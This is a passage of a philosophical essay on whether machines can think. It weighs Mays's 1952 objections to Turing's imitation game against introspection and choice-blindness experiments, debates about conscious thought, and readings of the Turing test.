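Later psychologists asked whether people know what leads them to their judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report setting out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

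In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered some apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer Tide when the experimenter asked them to name a detergent. Over eight such cues, the average rate of the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs well but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

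Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly have caused such a response, as an onlooker would, instead of looking inward. They are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect.

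*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing, because introspection is about the process of deciding, and the position of the stockings is a cause of that process, not part of it. The objection seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude about Mays from the experiment. A shopper who says the right-hand pair is best has made a conscious judgment. She is wrong about why she made it, but Mays never required a thinker to know all the causes of her thoughts. The experiment would count against him only if he had also required her to know her real reasons.

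### Choice blindness

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that used a card trick. The experimenter showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, he had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. He laid the pictures face down and slid over the face that the person had rejected, covering the other card with his sleeve. Then he asked the person why they had chosen the face now in front of them.

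People spotted the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Some people explained their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, a person who had picked a blonde might cite dark hair as the reason. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations for faces people had really chosen. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) found that people noticed no more than a third of the switches when choosing jam and tea, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

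The effect depends a good deal on how the experimenter runs the study. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the procedure but had an expert guide some people through describing how they had chosen. Those people caught 80% of the switches. The guidance evidently helped them notice something about their own choices that they would otherwise have overlooked. In the three experiments of *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so some people in the original study may have stayed silent out of trust or politeness.

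*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) is the most direct challenge. Its two experiments, with 64 people in all, used a computer instead of sleight of hand and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on the switched trials whether or not people said anything, and the researchers concluded that participants had noticed and kept quiet. But a wide pupil is poor evidence of conscious noticing. It shows that the person registered the mismatch, and if they were unaware of it, they registered it unconsciously. The researchers also asked participants afterwards to pick out the switched trials, which is better evidence for their view, since people who can do that probably noticed at the time.

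So it would be rash to rely heavily on the 13% figure. The criticism does not undermine the more modest finding that some people sincerely give reasons for a choice they did not make. This finding matters for any definition of thinking based on what people will endorse afterwards.

### Solutions that arrive unprepared

The most famous examples of unconscious thinking come from mathematicians. Henri Poincaré had put his mathematics aside for a journey when, stepping onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to him to have led to the idea. Jacques Hadamard reported that when a noise woke him, a solution he had long searched for appeared at once, and it was quite different from anything he had tried. Nisbett and Wilson quote both men,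 along with Henry James, who dropped an idea into "the deep well of unconscious cerebration" and hoped that it would return more substantial.

In 1952 Mays cited Hadamard's book on mathematical invention to support his claim that feeling and a sense of beauty matter in mathematics. He did not mention the book's account of unconscious work, which is evidence against the other half of his definition.

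These are anecdotes, and people who have a sudden insight may forget the half-conscious steps before it. Perhaps the break merely helped Poincaré drop a bad approach, and he did the rest quickly as he boarded. An experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier in 1931 makes such explanations less likely as general ones. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. The person was typically building a pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked how the idea had come, people said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees.

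Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the subjects mentioned the moving cord, and even they may have been guessing. Maier also tried twirling a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Everyone who saw the twirling weight before the moving cord credited the weight and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

While the shoppers choosing stockings were unaware only of a bias, Maier's subjects were unaware of the step from a swinging cord to a swinging weight to a way of reaching both ends. Anyone would call that step thinking if a person had taken it deliberately. One can reply that it was a mere association, and that the real thinking began when the person saw that the idea would work. The same reply applies to Poincaré, since he had to recognise that his idea was right. But a great many ideas could have come to him on the omnibus, and a process that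 produces the right one after weeks of failure does a large share of the problem-solving.

### Carruthers: judgments are never conscious

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes much further than any of these experiments. He argues that nobody has ever made a conscious judgment.

He accepts that people have a stream of consciousness. In an interview with Scientific American, he said that inner speech and visual imagery are conscious, and that these are what we usually mean when we say "I just had a thought". He uses "thought" more narrowly, for judging, deciding or intending, which he takes to have no sensory character. If the words "it's going to rain" run through your mind, you might be judging that it will rain, worrying that it might, or remembering a line from a play. The words are the same in each case, so to know which you are doing, you have to interpret them using whatever else you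 know about your situation.

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, explains this by proposing a single mental faculty that we use to understand minds, including our own. It receives only sensory material, such as sights, sounds, inner speech and mental images, and has no direct access to our judgments. We work out what we think much as we work out what a friend thinks, but with more evidence and so quickly that we don't notice we are interpreting. If this faculty sometimes gets it wrong, we would expect the confident explanations that people gave in the choice experiments.

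In *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), Carruthers argues that there is no conscious thought on either of the two main accounts of what makes a mental state conscious. On the first account, a state is conscious if the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. He holds that the brain broadcasts only sensory material, which leaves judgments out. On the second, a state is conscious if its owner is aware of it without interpreting anything, and he holds that we are never aware of our judgments in that way.

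The argument depends heavily on the claim that only sensory material is broadcast. If a judgment could be broadcast along with the words that express it, as the meaning of a sentence seems to come with its sound, the judgment would be conscious on the first account. Carruthers also makes the related claim that people never consciously decide to act. Joshua Shepherd argues in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* that Carruthers fails to establish this.

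### Whether thinking has an experience of its own

Other philosophers answer Carruthers by pointing to the experience of thinking. David Pitt, an American philosopher, argues that each conscious thought has its own feel. His main argument is based on an ability we all apparently have. When you think that the shops are shut, you can tell straight away, without inferring it from evidence, that you are thinking and not tasting or hearing something. You can also tell that you are thinking this and not that the shops are open. Pitt holds that you could not do this unless thinking that the shops are shut felt different from thinking anything else.

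In a second argument, a French speaker and someone who knows no French hear the same news bulletin. The sounds are the same, but their experiences surely differ, and the obvious difference is that one of them understands. Some people also report thoughts with neither words nor pictures. People with total aphantasia cannot form mental images in any of the senses, yet they don't seem to lack conscious thoughts.

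Marbe used the term *Bewusstseinslage* for states that were plainly present in consciousness but that the observer could barely describe or not describe at all. Examples were Külpe's passing doubt over the second weight and Roetteken's sense of remembering what the task was. These look like conscious states that are neither words nor images, so Marbe's experiments give Pitt some support even though they found no conscious mark of judgment.

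Carruthers can explain much of this. The French speaker hears separate words where the other listener hears a stream of noise, and she attends to different things and feels differently about them. When somebody reports a wordless thought, Carruthers can say that she interpreted herself so quickly that she seems to have observed the thought directly. Pitt's main argument is open to a similar reply, because a fast, reliable interpretation would also seem to the thinker like immediate knowledge. Such reports are unlikely to settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what they describe.

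Mays needs Pitt to be more or less right. If Carruthers is right, no human being has ever met the epistemic definition.

### A dilemma for the epistemic definition

*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* proposes a rule for arguments like this one. We should reject a criterion of thinking if it implies that people don't think, or that we can't tell whether they do, in cases where we know well enough that they do. We also have to apply the criterion to people and machines alike. Otherwise we could easily require a machine to be conscious of every step without requiring the same of a mathematician.

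Mays could keep the definition strict and accept the consequences. Poincaré would then have been thinking when he worked at his desk and again when he recognised the answer, but what happened in between would be only activity in his brain. This position is consistent, and some people will find it natural, but it implies that the most original step in the discovery was not thinking. It also implies that a machine would have to judge each proposition consciously in order to think. Even a machine that is conscious in some other way, say because it feels pain, would not be thinking if it did its sums unconsciously.

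The alternative is to weaken the definition so that a process counts as thinking if the person can consciously endorse the result. The bookkeeper can look back at her column and confirm the total, and Poincaré could confirm his idea. But the ability to endorse a result has little to do with how one got it. I can consciously accept a calculator's total, but that doesn't make the calculator's work my thinking. People in the card experiments endorsed choices they had never made. It would help to require that the person endorse the reasons as well as the result, which is close to what Boghossian asked of conscious reasoning. But Maier's subjects would fail this test, since they were wrong about what had helped them.

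The weakened version still requires a machine to be conscious, though only at the end, when it endorses the answer. One could ask why the endorsement has to be conscious. A language model can recheck an answer, find a mistake and withdraw the answer, although it may misreport how it reached it. If endorsement is valuable because it involves checking and correcting, a machine could qualify without any experience. But this argument replaces the epistemic definition with a process definition.

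### Searle's requirement of access

In 1990 Searle argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. This allows for unconscious thought while keeping the link to consciousness. On this view, you still believe that Paris is in France when you are asleep, because the belief can become conscious when you wake. The growth of the fatty coating around your nerve fibres is also unconscious, but it isn't mental because it could never become a conscious thought.

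A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, though they are the same substance. Searle held that the difference lies in how the substance seems to the man. While the desire is unconscious, only events in his nerve cells are occurring, and Searle thought that no description of nerve cells could settle whether he wants water or H2O. In Searle's view, it is a desire for water because those cells can produce a conscious desire for water.

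The bookkeeper passes this test easily, since she can bring her mind back from lunch and attend to the column. Poincaré's hidden steps were thinking if they could have become conscious, but not if they were of a kind that nobody could ever be aware of, like the processing by which the brain works out distance from what the two eyes see. Nobody knows which they were, and it is difficult to find out because the test requires only that they be accessible "in principle". Searle allowed that an injury or repression might block access to a state that is still mental, so a person's failure to become aware of something does not prove that it is inaccessible in principle.

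One can also doubt the premise about nerve cells. The man will drink from a bottle labelled "water" and ignore one labelled "H2O" because of how his brain stores and uses the two labels. That looks like a difference between wanting water and wanting H2O that doesn't depend on how anything seems to him. And if Carruthers is right that judgments never become conscious, Searle's requirement would imply that there are no judgments.

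A machine would meet Searle's requirement only if its states could become conscious, and he holds that no program can guarantee this. So for Searle, as for Mays, whether machines can think depends on whether they can be conscious.

Some of Mays's remarks fit a looser position better than they fit his definition. He wrote that we usually reserve "thinking" for beings with "a peculiar complex of mental characteristics". On the looser position, only a conscious being can think, but not all of its thoughts need to be conscious, or even able to become so. This counts the bookkeeper, the people with the cords and Poincaré on the omnibus as thinking, and excludes any machine that has no experience. But a conscious being also has unconscious processes that are not thinking, such as digestion and temperature regulation. Distinguishing its unconscious thinking from these requires a criterion other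 than consciousness, and an unconscious machine might meet that criterion too.

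## Thinking defined by results

Someone who gives up on consciousness as the mark of thinking can define thinking by its results instead. Mays accused Turing of doing this. Such a definition is called "operational", a term from physics.

### Measuring rods and thermometers

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, introduced operational definitions in *The Logic of Modern Physics* in 1927. Albert Einstein had shown that physicists did not know what they meant by saying that two distant events happened at the same time, because nobody had said how to find out. Bridgman wanted to prevent another such surprise. He proposed that a concept means no more than what we do to apply it, or in his words, "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, to call a table two metres long is to say that a metre rod fits along it exactly twice, and the table has no other "real"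 length that the measurement might miss.

The standard objection to Bridgman's view is that if a test defines a concept, two different tests define two concepts. Carpenters can measure length with a rod, but astronomers have to work out the distance to a star from angles and light, so "length" would be a different concept in astronomy and in carpentry. A mercury thermometer depends on a liquid expanding and an infrared one on radiation, so they would define two kinds of temperature. Bridgman accepted this and said that strictly we ought to use two names. Most philosophers have found this consequence unacceptable. When two thermometers disagree, a nurse concludes that at least one of them is wrong, which makes sense only if both measure the same thing and neither defines it.

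A strict operational definition also makes it impossible for a result to be misleading. If "fever" simply means a reading above 38 degrees, then a child who holds the thermometer against a hot-water bottle has a fever. Mays makes the same kind of objection to defining thinking by its results. If thinking means giving the right answers, then it is impossible to give them without thinking.

### Berkeley's giant brains

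Edmund Berkeley, who had worked on the US Navy's early computers, gave a plain example of such a definition in his book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949). He argued that a machine can think because it can handle information, "calculate, conclude, and choose", and perform reasonable operations with information.

The conclusion follows only if thinking means performing such operations, and that definition is very easy to satisfy. In the same book Berkeley described Simon, a teaching model that handled only the numbers from 0 to 3. Simon could add two of these numbers and tell which was greater, so by Berkeley's standard it thinks.

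One can accept this and say that Simon does think, but very little. Berkeley's choice of verbs is harder to defend. If a machine "concludes" as a juror does, he has assumed what he set out to prove. If it "concludes" in the sense that one relay closes when two others have closed, the premise is true but irrelevant to thinking as people ordinarily understand it. Mays quoted Hartree's warning that words such as "choice" and "judgment" may mislead when people apply them to mechanism.

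Mays objected that any bank of relays that gives the correct answer now counts as thinking. This describes Berkeley's position quite well, but whether it describes Turing's depends on what Turing claimed his test showed.

### Four claims about a test

Discussions of the test often confuse four claims, and drink-driving law helps to keep them apart. In 1967 Britain made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Someone might say any of the following about that limit:

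- "Drunk" means being over the limit.
- Everyone over the limit is drunk, though other people may be drunk too.
- Being over the limit is good evidence of being drunk.
- Courts should ask whether a driver was over the limit, and stop asking whether he was drunk.

We can refute the claim about meaning just by describing, without contradiction, a man who is over the limit and sober. We have to find such a man to refute the claim that everyone over the limit is drunk. The claim about evidence can still be true even if there are many such men, as long as they are unusual. The proposal to ask a different question is neither true nor false, so a critic has to show that it is a bad idea, perhaps because the new question leaves out what we wanted to know.

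If we replace "is drunk" with "thinks", and "is over the limit" with "does well in the imitation game", we get four claims about Turing's test. Mays argued mainly against the claim about meaning. His examples of the painful tooth and middle C, if they work, show that statements about minds differ in meaning from statements about behaviour. Someone can agree with him about that and still accept the test.

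Descartes believed that thinking belongs to an immaterial soul, so he did not define it by behaviour. He also believed that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he would therefore have accepted the Turing test as a good test of his conviction that there cannot be thinking machines. For him, passing the test would have been sufficient for thinking, but it would not have been part of what the word "thinking" means.

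### Which claim Turing made

Many readers have taken Turing to be defining thinking. Mays wrote that Turing "substitutes a definition" for the study of ordinary usage. In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy discussed "the Turing definition of thinking". They liked that it was operational and, as Gonçalves notes, that it involved "no metaphysical notions of consciousness, ego and the like". But they objected that a machine with a complete list of ready-made answers would satisfy the definition. Block later called it an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence, and Hodges, in his biography of Turing, called it an operational definition of thinking.

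Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's article, replied that the text does not support those who read it as defining thinking. Turing calls the game a "criterion" for thinking, and he says at the start that "instead of attempting such a definition" he will replace the question. The second statement does not settle the matter, because "such a definition" refers to one based on ordinary usage, and Turing could decline to give that kind and still offer another.

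Copeland's better evidence is an objection that Turing raises against himself. A man who pretended to be a machine would do badly because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might likewise fail the test because it does something that we ought to call thinking but that is very different from what a man does. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one" and answers only that it need not trouble us if a machine does well. He therefore allowed that something could think and still fail the test. Copeland compares passing the test to breathing unaided, which is enough to show that someone is alive, although a person may be alive without it. Gonçalves uses a 1951 letter to support the same point. In it, Turing told the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that nobody would ever make a man by building a machine, and that the machine would be "another species of the thinking genus".

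Turing was blunter in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a debate on the BBC's Third Programme in January 1952, three months before Mays's article appeared. Turing and Newman spoke with Jefferson and Richard Braithwaite, the Cambridge philosopher who led the discussion. Asked at the end of the introduction for a definition of thinking, Turing said that he did not want to give one. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, quotes him as adding that if he had to define it, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". This joke about introspection is closer to Mays's view than to Berkeley's.

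He then described a new version of the test, in which a jury with no expert knowledge of machines replaces the single interrogator. *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of two books of essays on Turing, cites his proposal to call the machines that pass "Grade A", because calling them thinking machines would beg the question. He said that whether machines could pass was not the same question as whether they think, but was close enough for his purpose and raised much the same difficulties. About 100,000 people heard the programme, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, and several of those the BBC polled complained that the speakers had avoided giving a definition.

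Copeland seems to be right. Of the four claims, Turing openly made only the proposal to change the question, and a writer in The Spectator (1951) had already recommended his new question as less vague than the old one. Turing probably also believed that doing well would be sufficient for thinking, since that is the natural reading of "criterion" and of his reply to his own objection. Mays had some excuse for misreading him, because Turing had called the original question too meaningless to discuss and predicted that people would come to use the words differently. A reader could easily conclude that he was giving "thinking" a new meaning.

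Understanding what Turing intended does not answer Mays's complaint that he had changed the subject. A patient who asks whether a surgeon is honest will not be satisfied to hear that nobody has ever sued him, unless someone explains how the absence of lawsuits bears on his honesty. Turing said that his new question was "closely related" to the old one, but he never quite explained how.

### Intelligence in the eye of the interrogator

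*Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) draws on the last section of a 1948 report by Turing, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends on "our own state of mind and training" no less than on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we have little temptation to imagine intelligence. One man might therefore consider an object intelligent and another not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour.

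Turing then described the first imitation game, an experiment he said he had done in a less tidy form. Two rather poor chess players, A and C, sit in separate rooms, and an operator works a "paper machine", a set of rules for playing chess that he follows with pencil and paper. C plays against either A or the paper machine and may find it quite difficult to tell which.

Proudfoot concludes that Turing treated intelligence somewhat as many philosophers treat colour. On their account, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, in the actual world and in a game with no limit on the questions. The "actual world" condition excludes imaginary machines that nobody could build. Like Copeland, Proudfoot takes this to be a sufficient condition and not a definition, but it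 makes the observer's response part of what thinking is.

The interpretation explains some odd features of the game. A behaviourist who wanted to test a machine could simply set it problems, without a hidden human competitor, deception, or a score based on how often the interrogator goes wrong. The interpretation also explains why Turing wanted average interrogators. An expert such as Mays, who had helped to build a logic machine and knew how it struck out combinations, is in the position of the second man in Turing's example.

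But Turing's 1948 sentence is about what makes us *regard* something as intelligent, and people usually speak of a "temptation" to imagine something when they think it would be a mistake. Proudfoot replies in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) that if the observer's state of mind only introduced error, Turing would hardly have built his test around an observer who imagines intelligence in a machine. That is a fair reply, but it runs into another difficulty. An interrogator who goes wrong has taken the machine for a person rather than found a machine intelligent, and people would normally say that he was mistaken about what he was talking to. We make no such mistake when a tomato looks red to us, because we can see perfectly well that it is a tomato.

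The philosopher James Moor connects the two questions more simply, by treating success in the game as evidence of thinking. Good evidence can mislead, so we could change our minds if a machine did well once and badly afterwards. Proudfoot objects that Turing was not using the game to find out about inner processes. She reports that Turing agreed when Newman said in the 1952 broadcast that, as he understood the test, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method". Moor may therefore be wrong about what Turing had in mind, but his account may still be the best reason for taking the test seriously.

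### Human-like answers and correct ones

The game also differs from Berkeley's definition, and from Mays's description of it, in what a machine must do to succeed. Mays listed deliberate mistakes among the attributes of Turing's machine, but when he stated his main charge, he wrote of relays that give "the correct answer".

Since the machine has to imitate human slowness and error, one that always answered correctly would lose. Its mistakes would also have to be the kind people make. Turing remarked that a machine with a mechanical fault would probably be detected because it made the wrong sort of mistake. The wrong sum in his sample dialogue is one a person could easily produce, by forgetting to carry 1 from the tens column to the hundreds.

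Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a machine does something its designers did not intend, from "errors of conclusion", in which it states something false. A machine that plays the imitation game well makes errors of conclusion while functioning perfectly. Even Newman blurred this distinction in the broadcast when he spoke of "scoring on correct answers", though he may only have meant satisfactory ones.

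Mays can repair his charge by replacing "correct" with "human-like". He would still be objecting to a test that looks only at results. The change matters more to anyone who wants to use the test, because failing it would then be almost no evidence that a machine can't think. *The Legacy of Alan Turing* describes two ways in which a thinker could fail. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, pointed out that human experts are often bad at explaining how they reach their judgments, so a machine could give itself away by explaining too well. Robert French proposed questions that depend on a lifetime of human associations, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. A machine that ran a mine on the Moon superbly might be unable to answer. The reviewers reply that it could pretend to be a foreigner. That might save it in the game, but it also confirms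 that the questions have little to do with whether it can think.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that critics have judged Turing's test by contests that other people devised. He blames Joseph Weizenbaum, whose program ELIZA (1966) gave scripted replies in the manner of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum described his experiment as a striking form of Turing's test. In the 1990s an annual prize for chatbots took up the same idea, and a program called PC Therapist won it in each of the first three years. According to Gonçalves, Turing instead expected human fallibility to come naturally from teaching a machine. In a talk of about 1951, Turing warned against arranging the machine's lessons to produce a structure the teacher had planned in advance, which he called "a gross form of cheating", nearly as bad as hiding a person in the machine. Gonçalves concludes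 that a machine can qualify only if nobody has engineered it specially to pass.

The quotation about cheating is strong evidence that Turing was not defining thinking by results, since on an operational definition no way of passing can be cheating. But Gonçalves's rule is stricter than any Turing followed. In 1950 he wrote that the machine would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator", and on the radio he said it was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The rule also helps Mays's case, because if we must know how a machine produced its answers before we count them, the answers alone are not enough.

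Gonçalves reports that language models can now pass the Turing test. In 1950, Turing predicted that machines would succeed in about fifty years, but only in five-minute conversations. In 1952, he said it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass a test with no questions barred.

### Whether Jefferson had to be a solipsist

Turing's main argument for judging by outward signs is his reply to Jefferson, who had asked for a sonnet written from felt emotion. A solipsist believes that his own mind is the only one he can know to exist, and Turing thought that Jefferson's demand led in that direction. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

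1. If thinking requires felt thoughts and emotions, only the thinker can be sure that it is going on.
2. In that case, nobody can know that anyone else thinks.
3. Jefferson, like everyone else, believes that other people think.
4. So he must be willing to judge by what others say and do, and he should judge machines in the same way.

Mays rejected the move from the first step to the second. He held that we are directly aware of our own mental states, but that this does not require certainty about them or exclude indirect knowledge of other people's. He seems plainly right. Turing's wording shifts from how one could "be sure" that a machine thinks to how one could "know" that a man does, and we know a great deal that we cannot observe directly. Geologists, for example, know from the way earthquake waves travel through the Earth that part of its core is liquid.

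Turing attributed solipsism only to "the most extreme form of this view", and he did not suppose that Jefferson held it. He thought most people who argued from consciousness would give up the argument when they saw that it led to solipsism, and would then accept the test. Mays answered that Jefferson could reject both solipsism and the test. Jefferson could reject the test as a definition of thought, but it is harder for him to reject it as evidence, because much of our indirect knowledge of other minds comes from conversation.

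The remaining claim is that we should judge machines by the same signs we use to judge people. Turing suggested that people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than argue their way to a belief in other minds. If that convention were our only basis for the belief, extending it to machines would be a courtesy, and Mays could decline without making a mistake. Most philosophers have hoped for a better justification.

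The oldest proposal is John Stuart Mill's 1865 argument from analogy. When I burn my hand, I feel pain and cry out. Other people have bodies like mine and also cry out when they burn their hands, so they presumably feel pain too. The well-known weakness is that I am generalising from one case, my own. In practice this does not worry us much, because other people resemble us in nearly every way, including how they were born and what is inside their heads.

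A machine may resemble us in conversation and in little else. This gives Mays a reason, which he did not state, for treating the same words differently when a machine produces them. The interrogator cannot take the other differences into account, because Turing's test hides everything but the words. Turing defended this by arguing that many of the hidden differences are irrelevant. Nobody cares, he said on the radio, that the brain "has the consistency of cold porridge". That difference is no doubt irrelevant, but someone who argues by analogy from his own case alone cannot tell which differences matter, so he should become less confident as they accumulate.

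He has another reason for caution if the machine's makers designed it to resemble a person. A stick insect looks like a twig because birds ate the ones that didn't, so the resemblance is no evidence that it is made of wood. Likewise, if engineers designed a machine to talk as people do, its talk may resemble ours for a reason unrelated to thinking. Turing could answer that looking like a twig is easy, but that nothing could keep up an unrestricted conversation without thinking. His argument would then rest on what could explain the conversation rather than on analogy.

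Moor made an argument of that kind in 1976. His reason for believing that another person thinks was that thinking is part of the theory that best explains the person's behaviour. That theory includes certain inner information processes, and he saw no reason why he could not use the same inference to come to know that a computer thinks. An argument to the best explanation requires only that no rival theory explains the behaviour as well, so the computer need not have a body like ours.

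Mays offered rival explanations, pointing out that a sonnet might come from a bank of relays or "a regiment of monkeys hammering away on typewriters" rather than from thoughts and feelings. If a machine said it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. These examples show that sonnets do not logically imply feelings, but they are poor explanations. Monkeys who had typed a sonnet by luck would not go on to defend its first line under questioning, and a record cannot respond to what the examiner has just said. Turing made much the same point about Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance", which he took to cover a machine with a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

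The relays are a better rival to the claim that a machine thinks, because they exist in the machine and produce its answers. But nerve cells produce our answers, and we do not conclude that nobody thinks. Turing complained in the broadcast that as soon as one can see cause and effect at work in the brain, one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. An account of the parts counts against the claim that a machine thinks only if it shows that they are doing something much cruder than the answers suggested, as in a gramophone.

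Even where Moor's argument succeeds, it does not give Mays what he asked for, because the theory explains the answers by inner information processes and would explain them equally well if those processes were unconscious. We also infer that other people are conscious because they are so like us, and this inference is weakest for machines. Moor's argument therefore supports the claim that a machine thinks under a process definition, but not under the epistemic one. It also gives us a reason to look inside the machine, which Newman said the test did not allow. An engineer who can open the machine can rule out the gramophone more easily than an interrogator at a teleprinter can.

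## The man with the pin: what one correct answer shows

Mays thought the workings of a machine mattered because a correct answer can be reached in almost any way. Before introducing the man with the pin, he discussed intelligence tests. He wrote that a suitably modified machine could do Raven's matrices, in which children choose the missing piece of a pattern, much faster than children can. People might even talk of the machine's IQ, he added, but nobody would seriously call it intelligent. "What is important is not what it does, but how it does it", he argued, and he thought intelligence testers had overlooked this.

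A few lines later, Mays describes a man who stabs a pin at the back page of the *Sporting Chronicle* and hits the name of the Derby winner. Mays says this doesn't show that the man has exercised conscious judgment, or that he has diligently studied "Oakeshott and Griffith's Guide to the Classics".

### The book the man had not read

The classics in *A Guide to the Classics, or How to Pick the Derby Winner* (Griffith and Oakeshott, 1936, digital edition 2017) are a group of famous English horse races, though a reader of a philosophy journal might take it for a book about Greek and Latin authors. Guy Griffith was a classical scholar, and Michael Oakeshott became a famous political philosopher. Both were fellows of Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge. Contemporary Thinkers' *A Guide to the Classics* quotes a remark that the book disappointed many students of political philosophy, who had expected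 Plato and Aristotle.

Its main maxim is that a horse can be expected to win the Derby only if one of its parents won or was placed in the Derby or the St Leger. The philosopher John Gray, in *Hobby Horses*, doubts that such rules would have made anyone money consistently. In 1929 Griffith collapsed in a Vienna railway station on reading that a horse on which he had bet half his studentship money had lost by a short head. He later won enough from betting to buy a Rolls-Royce.

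Oakeshott returned to the book in a footnote to his essay "Rationalism in Politics", quoted in the foreword to the 2017 edition of Griffith and Oakeshott. He recalled that he and Griffith had taken care to say that precise rules have limits, and that picking the winner also takes some intelligence that the rules do not supply. Some readers had wanted an infallible method and thought they had been "sold a pup". So Mays was contrasting the pin with a book whose authors thought that following it was not enough.

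### The form of the argument

The man with the pin reached the right answer without judging anything about the horses. However rare such cases may be, this one is enough to refute the general claim that whoever reaches the right answer has exercised judgment.

Mays had already made a similar argument about Turing's sonnet-writing machine. He used q for the writing of the sonnet and p for the thoughts and feelings that Jefferson had demanded behind it. When q happens, he said, it does not follow that p caused it. Logicians call the mistake he had in mind "affirming the consequent": if p then q, and q, therefore p. A person who sees a wet street and concludes that it must have rained makes this mistake, because the council may have washed the road.

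Mays was right about the logic, but people often reason sensibly from effects to causes. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash also goes from q to p, and she has good grounds if the rash is much more common in people with measles than in people without it. So to weigh a correct answer as evidence of judgment, we need to know how easily it could have been reached without judgment.

Mays's examples differ enormously in how easily luck could produce the right answer. In a field of twenty horses, a pin has one chance in twenty of finding the winner. A monkey hitting keys at random, on a typewriter with only 26 letters and a space bar, has about one chance in 10⁵³ of typing "shall I compare thee to a summers day" at the first attempt. Arithmetic can also be very hard to get right by luck. Turing gives "Multiply 3540675445 by 7076345687" as an operation a machine might carry out. The answer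 has twenty digits, so a single correct reply practically rules out a guess. How much one correct answer shows therefore depends partly on how many wrong answers were possible, and the pin example is persuasive partly because so few horses run in a race.

But ruling out a guess does not show that anyone used judgment, because the person who gives the twenty-digit answer may have read it off a calculator.

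### Four things the pin lacks

A good judge of horses differs from the man with the pin in at least four ways. She is more reliable, meaning she is right more often. She is sensitive to evidence. If the horse she favoured went lame, she would choose another, but the pin would still land in the same place. She has reasons, in roughly Boghossian's sense, because she takes certain facts about the horse to support her choice. And she makes a conscious judgment about the race.

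The man is conscious too, and may be concentrating hard on his pin, but he makes no conscious judgment about the horses' chances. Mays mentions only this lack, but the other three are also missing, so we can't tell from the example which of the four matters. We can find out more by changing the case so that some of them are present and others are not.

Suppose a gang of race-fixers watches where the pin lands and makes sure the chosen horse wins. The man is now perfectly reliable, but he is no more a judge of horses than before, because his choice still doesn't depend on any fact about them. If he keeps a record of his results, he will eventually have an excellent reason to expect his next choice to win. Drawing that conclusion takes judgment, but the judgment is about his pin and requires no knowledge of horses.

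A man who copies a good tipster is reliable for a different reason. His choices change with the evidence, but only because the tipster's choices change. If the newspaper misprints the tip, he backs the wrong horse. He has a good reason for his bet, because the tipster is usually worth following, but that reason doesn't concern this horse's merits. Most people would say he used some judgment in choosing a tipster and none in choosing the horse.

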